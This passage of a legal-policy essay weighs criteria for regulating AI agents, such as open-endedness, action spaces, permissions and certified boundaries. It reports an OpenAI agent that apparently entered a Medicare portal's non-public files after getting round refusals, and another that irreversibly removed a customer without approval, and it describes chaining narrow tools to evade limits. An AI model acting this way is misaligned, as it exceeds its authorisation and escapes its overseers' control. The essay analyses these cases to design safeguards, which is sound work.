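Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. They treat AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level, as open-ended to human experts, who could learn from its strategies and still lose to its later ones. A perfect player would never find these strategies new, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

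The definition also requires the system to run forever. If the shop closes after night 1,000, no harder copy follows the last one, so the novelty condition is not met. Even if the shop stays open, no log can settle the question, because a harder copy might always come later. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a version with a time limit. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, stays open-ended for about a month of training before novelty levels off. A law that used this version would need to set a time limit, which could become as outdated as the eight-hour threshold.

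A statute could name an observer, much as courts use an imaginary reasonable person. Hughes and colleagues point out that fixing the observer makes the definition objective, and they suggest measuring novelty and learnability by having people or an LLM judge them, or by fitting a statistical model. But a developer would need a long series of outputs to classify a product before release, and an inspector would have to run many identical copies of the system to estimate an expected error. A developer could also argue about what counts as an output, since the script's category depends on whether its output is the day's additions or the total.

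The result also would not show how dangerous a system is. AlphaGo qualifies as open-ended, though it can only play Go. Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that the LLMs of the time did not qualify, at least to an observer who could model their training data, because training on a fixed dataset cannot produce endless novelty. They allowed that new information in a model's context might change this. An LLM agent that runs experiments and reads the results might therefore be open-ended even if the model inside it is not. China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it evolves beyond human expectations, a similar criterion that is just as hard for an inspector to apply.

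### Does "general-purpose" already cover the range of tasks?

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, and a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The chatbot and the coding agent qualify as general-purpose AI systems. The refund agent probably does not, because its four functions serve only one purpose, even though its model could do many things. The script does not qualify because it is not an AI system.

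This is a workable measure of breadth, but it groups the chatbot, which cannot change anything, with the coding agent. The main duties that come with the term also fall on the company that makes the model, whatever anyone later builds with it.

To make generality measurable, the Act's preamble treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data using a specified method. The billion-parameter threshold is also outdated, since a phone can now run a model of that size.

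A range with "no set limit" differs slightly from a wide range, because it depends on whether anyone has restricted what the system is for. The European Commission's draft guidelines come close to this idea by presuming that a system sold for general use is also meant for high-risk uses unless its provider consistently excludes them. EU law already has a term for wide-ranging models and may soon have a presumption about systems sold without limits, so a separate category of "open-ended" systems would mostly duplicate them.

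### Where testing in advance stops being complete

Regulators still have good reason to give an unlimited range of tasks some legal weight, because once the range is unlimited, tests before release can no longer cover all of it.

A tester can estimate the refund agent's error rate without trying every possible complaint, by running the agent on a few thousand complaints drawn at random from the shop's records and counting the wrong refunds. If the agent gets 2% of them wrong, it should get about 2% of future complaints wrong too, as long as customers keep sending similar ones. For the coding agent, the tester has no such set of tasks to draw from, because nobody has said what developers will ask for, so an error rate of 2% would describe only the tasks the tester chose.

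Results vary widely with the choice of tasks. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area, so a different mix of tasks would change the overall figure. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

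*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data from inside companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about AI's current abilities. The exact ratios are open to dispute, partly because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Regulators can more safely conclude that a result from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

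Anthropic likewise argues that pre-release tests cannot fully show how an agent will behave, because its behaviour depends on the user and the product as well as the model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells agents and argues in the same study against requiring approval for every action. But its data support the point about testing, because no pre-release test could have shown that experienced users would approve less and interrupt more.

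Tests of a chatbot are incomplete too, since people can ask it anything. An agent can do grave harm even when its range of tasks is very narrow, such as only moving reactive chemicals or only setting the dose on a hospital pump. The refund agent could ruin the shop if the payment program had no limit. A law that identified dangerous systems by their unlimited range of tasks would be stricter with a homework helper than with the agent that sets the pump's dose.

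These objections rule out open-endedness as the definition of an agent or as a measure of risk, but not as a basis for deciding what evidence a developer must provide. A developer that declares a limited range of tasks and enforces it by technical means could rely on tests of a sample from that range. If a developer sets no limit, it would have to monitor its product after sale and report serious failures, in addition to testing before release. How strict these duties were would depend on a separate measure of the harm the system could do.

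In this role, an unlimited range meets four of the five requirements for a workable criterion reasonably well. The developer knows before release what range it has declared. An outsider can compare the declaration with the advertising and test whether the system refuses tasks outside that range. A developer that declares a narrow range to avoid the duties loses sales, because its product then has to stay within that range. The rule has no threshold of hours or parameters that could go out of date. It does badly only on matching risk, so the law would need the separate measure of harm.

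The shop's refund agent could qualify for the lighter treatment. The coding agent could qualify only if its developer restricted it to something like updating the prices on product pages. The chatbot's developer would have to keep monitoring it, though the developer's duties could be light because the chatbot has no tools. The script would easily qualify because it has only one task.

The rule still needs a way to decide when a declared range is too broad, because a developer might declare a range as wide as "all software tasks." A regulator could have two testers each draw their own sample of tasks from the declared range. If the testers find very different error rates, the range is too broad for test results to show how the system will perform.

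## An unbounded action space as a legal criterion

A declared range of tasks limits what people may ask an agent to do. The other criterion often proposed for LLM agents is an unbounded action space, where the action space is the set of actions an agent can take at a given moment. The idea is that a script, unlike an agent, has a fixed list of actions.

The term "action space" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. A researcher describes the problem as a set of states and specifies, for each state s, the set A(s) of actions the software can choose from. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the software chooses action a in state s. Another function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the action leads to state s′. In the board game Go, for example, the first player can place a stone on any of 361 points or pass, so A(s)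 has 362 members, and it generally shrinks as the board fills.

This definition separates an action from its effect. The same keypress may save a file or delete it, depending on what is on the screen, and that difference appears in P, not in A(s). A criterion based only on the action space therefore omits effects, which are what legislators mostly care about.

### Counting the actions

Suppose a chatbot writes answers of 1,000 tokens (words and parts of words) and chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. It has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible answers, which is a finite number but far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The number hardly matters, because a chatbot without tools cannot change anything, whichever answer it gives.

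A function that can pay any of 40 payees one of 500 fixed amounts has 40 × 500 = 20,000 possible actions. The whole list could be printed, but the actions on it can still lose money.

| System | One action | Possible actions | Worst direct result of one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that deletes the customer database | Calling it | 1 | The shop loses its customer records |
| Go program, empty board | Placing a stone or passing | 362 | A lost game |
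| Payment function | Choosing a payee and an amount | 20,000 | One wrong payment |
| Command line | Entering 200 characters, each from a set of 95 | About 10³⁹⁵ | Whatever the account and network allow |
| Chatbot | Writing a 1,000-token answer | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | A bad answer |

The count also depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, the chatbot has only 100,000 possible actions at each step. If a series of ten payments is a single action, the payment function has 20,000¹⁰ possible actions, or about 10⁴³.

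"Unbounded" also differs from "infinite". A steering system that can choose any angle from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right has infinitely many actions in theory, but an engineer can state its limits in one line. An LLM agent has a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length, so its developer could truthfully tell a court that it has finitely many actions at any moment. A statute that took "unbounded" to mean "infinite" might therefore not cover any LLM agents.

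A more generous reading of "unbounded" is that nobody can list in advance everything the system might do. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone can describe the possible effects in advance. For example, nobody can list every answer the chatbot might give, but "text that an employee reads" describes them all.

### One command line or sixty narrow tools

Counting tools is no better than counting actions. Suppose the online shop has an agent with 60 tools that each do one small job, such as reprinting a label or changing a delivery slot. The shop's coding agent might need only a command line, which lets it read, change and delete any file its account permits, install programs, write new ones and contact any address the network allows. A browser can likewise be used to check the weather or move money, depending on which accounts it is logged in to.

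*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that a new tool matters only if it expands what the agent can accomplish in its task. For example, a tool for deleting files adds nothing if the agent can already delete them from the command line.

An agent's action space becomes unbounded when it gets its first general-purpose tool. A law could define such a tool as one that accepts a program or command as input, or one that operates software made for people. The developer of a payment function can state the worst a call can do without knowing anything about the customer's computers, but the developer of a coding agent can't, because the worst outcome depends on the customer's files, passwords and network.

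Some tools would be hard to classify. An email function only sends messages, but it can be used to ask an employee to do anything that employee is able to do. A function that accepts any database query is general-purpose, but only within the database. A regulator would probably have to publish rulings on such cases.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

The phrase "action space" is also ambiguous. It can mean the authorised action space, which is the actions that the people responsible have allowed, or the reachable action space, which is the actions the agent can carry out with its tools, passwords and network connection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, uses the second sense and includes the systems an agent can communicate with. Singapore's framework also shifted to this sense when it replaced "permitted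 to take" with "can take".

The gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do often goes unnoticed until the agent does something surprising. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had never explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. The booking system evidently accepted the request, so the agent could remove the customer whether or not anyone had authorised it.

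### The Medicare portal

In a more serious case in Australia in June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who revealed the incident in September, said the agent did not appear at that stage to have accessed personal information.

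Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health agency. Then, early on June 19, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal.

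OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes this from his opening statement. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. Nobody disputes that an agent researching medical spending may read published statistics, but by OpenAI's own account, its agent could also act in ways nobody had directed.

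OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. It emailed the agency responsible for the portal on September 10, twelve weeks after the event. Without a technical barrier, people may learn that an agent has exceeded its authority only by reading the logs, and here that took nearly two months.

It is less certain that the agent broke into the portal at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived versions of the website's code directed visitors to data that needed no password. On this account, the agent may have followed the site's own directions. Albanese had said that it found a way around repeated refusals, but when the article appeared in September, neither side had released the agent's activity logs. The documents tabled in November give the government's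 version some support, because OpenAI's own email reported a security vulnerability and the agency confirmed that one existed. However, data left open by mistake would also be a vulnerability, so the documents don't settle whether the agent broke in.

The dispute shows that a statute about "authorised" actions has to specify whose authorisation counts. OpenAI accepts that nobody directed its models to act as they did, but the portal's owner may have unintentionally given everyone access. A court could reach different conclusions depending on whether it considers authorisation by the user, the developer or the owner of the system that the agent entered.

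The incident also shows that an agent's reach depends partly on how well other people secure their systems. OpenAI could have listed the websites the agent could contact, but it could hardly have listed the non-public files in advance, since it presumably did not know about the weakness in the portal.

### Permissions, effects and totals

A legislature could replace "unbounded" with limits that an inspector can look up. The simplest is a list of permissions, with everything else blocked. In July, ASD (2026) recommended limiting agents to the minimum permissions that their approved tasks require, which narrows the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. The refund agent's list would contain four functions and a limit of 100 euros, and the coding agent's would name folders, programs and websites.

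Permissions are often too coarse to match what people mean to allow. An account that can correct one customer's address can usually overwrite every address in the table, so an accurate list of permissions may still include some that allow disastrous actions.

A second approach sorts actions by their effects, such as spending money, disclosing personal data, operating physical equipment or doing something irreversible. The law could then require approval for only some classes. ASD recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would let lower-risk tasks run with less supervision within predefined limits. Under its framework, explicit human authorisation may be needed for high-risk actions and for those in which the agent has low confidence. The low-confidence trigger is hard to put into law because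 the agent's estimate of its confidence may be wrong.

Classes of effect are closer to what a legislature wants to prevent, and they do not depend on how the agent works. But drafters need to choose them carefully. The Medicare agent had no reported effect on money, physical equipment or personal data, and reading a file does not seem irreversible, so a law with only the four classes above might not have covered the incident. It would need another class for entering someone else's computer systems.

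Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tool and on what it would take to undo the action in practice. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover. A developer can change this property by making the agent write drafts that take effect only when someone releases them. If a developer adds this step to avoid stricter rules, the law has achieved its purpose.

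A third approach limits time and totals, much as the draft rules on weapons limit the duration and number of attacks. A limit on each action is not enough, because if the refund agent paid out 100 euros every ten seconds, it would make 8,640 payments a day, totalling 864,000 euros, without exceeding its limit. A cap of 20 refunds a day would limit the daily total to 2,000 euros. The agent could also get round the limit on each refund by splitting a refund of 150 euros into payments of 100 and 50, unless the payment program added up the refunds for each order.

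### Agency as a second axis

Safin and Balta keep Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency, which they define as what a system can perceive and affect. Agency therefore depends on access to data as well as tools. The table applies their levels to the shop.

| Agency level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the information it is given | The chatbot |
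| 2 | Safe local tools, with no access to outside systems | An agent that checks code in a sealed environment |
| 3 | Outside sources, which it can read but not change | An agent that looks up orders and parcels |
| 4 | Changes that are cheap to undo | An agent that drafts refunds for an employee to release |
| 5 | Changes that are costly to undo | The refund agent; the coding agent, if it can change the live website |

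Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and agency constrain each other. When an agent works with less supervision, people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so it should be able to do less. Powerful tools are acceptable if a person triggers each step, and an agent can work without close supervision if it can only read. They consider agents with both high autonomy and high agency the hardest to deploy, for technical and legal reasons.

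The agency axis separates read-only agents from more dangerous ones. It is also easier to certify than the autonomy axis, since the tools and permissions exist before the agent runs. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent in a public organisation sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. The developers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped this step as the classifier became more accurate. Instead, the agent refers a document to an expert when the classifier's confidence is low. This change increased the agent's autonomy without changing its tools.

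The agency levels would still make a rough legal test. The refund agent and the coding agent are both at Level 5, because both can do things that are hard to undo. Safin and Balta treat a limit built into a tool, such as the 100-euro cap, as reducing agency, but their scale doesn't record the amount.

Officials could also disagree about the levels. Safin and Balta put the document agent's emails at Level 4, as reversible actions, partly because the recipients can catch mistakes. This is reasonable for a misdirected invoice that a colleague can forward, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical report.

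The Medicare incident raises a doubt about the low risk they assign to unsupervised agents that technical limits confine to reading. The OpenAI agent apparently was not confined this way, so the incident does not contradict them. But confining it to reading would not have kept it away from the non-public files. A law should therefore specify which sources an agent can read as well as whether it can write.

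### Applying the five requirements

As a statutory criterion, "unbounded action space" does badly on most of the five requirements for workability. A developer cannot settle the classification before release if it depends on the customer's permissions. An outsider cannot check the number of possible actions, because it changes with the definition of an action. A developer could try to evade the rule by pointing to the agent's maximum output length. The phrase also does not track risk, because the chatbot has far more possible actions than the payment function. Although the phrase would not go out of date, this is of little use if nobody can apply it.

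A better criterion is whether the agent has a general-purpose tool and, if so, what enforced limits apply to it. The developer knows before release which tools it will supply. The customer usually sets the permissions, so the law could require the developer to supply default limits and could hold anyone who loosens them responsible for the result. An inspector can check the limits by using the agent's account to attempt forbidden actions.

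Enforced limits on a system's actions show the worst it can do, but not how likely that is. Its tools alone are a weaker guide to risk, because even a narrow tool can set a fatal dose on a hospital pump. The law would therefore still need to consider the kinds of effects a system can have.

This criterion should last fairly well, because the permissions stay the same when a developer replaces the model. But the agent may still be able to reach more, since a more capable model might find a flaw in the limits that the old one missed. ASD says that the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities can increase the risk of unexpected actions. Inspectors would therefore have to retest the limits with each substantially stronger model, which would take much less effort than repeating every test of the agent's work.

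### Narrow tools that add up to a broad one

The main difficulty is that a developer could evade this criterion by replacing a general-purpose tool with many narrow ones that together do the same work. An online shop might give an agent one tool that looks up a customer's address and another that edits the text of a product page. Each seems harmless, but an agent with both can publish every customer's address. Another tool might only save text files in a folder, but if the shop's server runs every file in that folder at midnight, the agent can in effect run any command by saving it there.

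An agent with 20 tools can make five calls in a row in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways, even before counting different inputs. The developer may not have intended what some of these sequences do, and an inspector would struggle to discover it by reading the list of tools. If the agent can pass work to other agents, it may also be able to use tools that are not on its own list.

The best reply is to certify the limits placed on the agent rather than the agent itself. An inspector would examine what the accounts, the network and the payment system allow, regardless of which calls the agent makes or in what order. If the agent's account cannot read customers' addresses, no combination of its tools can look them up and publish them.

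Safin and Balta support part of this reply. They recommend building limits into a tool's checks, so that it rejects a forbidden request even if the model makes one. But they describe limits on one tool at a time, and the tools for addresses and product pages could both pass such checks. The boundary has to cover all the tools together and control which data can come in and where it can go, much as a ship's operational envelope covers the whole ship as well as each system.

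A certificate for the coding agent might state that the agent works on a copy of the shop's code, that its account cannot open customer data, that it can contact only listed websites, and that its changes go live only when the developer releases them. An inspector can test all four statements without predicting what the agent will do. The same certificate could cover a different agent under the same limits if those limits passed the tests again.

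This reply is strong enough to make an enforced boundary a usable legal line, unlike an unbounded action space. A list of permitted websites that left out the Medicare portal would have kept the OpenAI agent away from it, but an agent limited to listed sites is much less useful for research.

A boundary also doesn't prevent harm from the actions it permits. If the waiting-list agent's job had included removing customers, a certificate would have allowed it to remove the wrong one. And if a company gives an office agent a manager's own login, the boundary is as wide as the manager's job, so the certificate rules out very little. The company would have to rely on requiring approval for payments, disclosures and irreversible acts. Even then, the agent could email a colleague with wider access to ask for help, and the colleague might agree.
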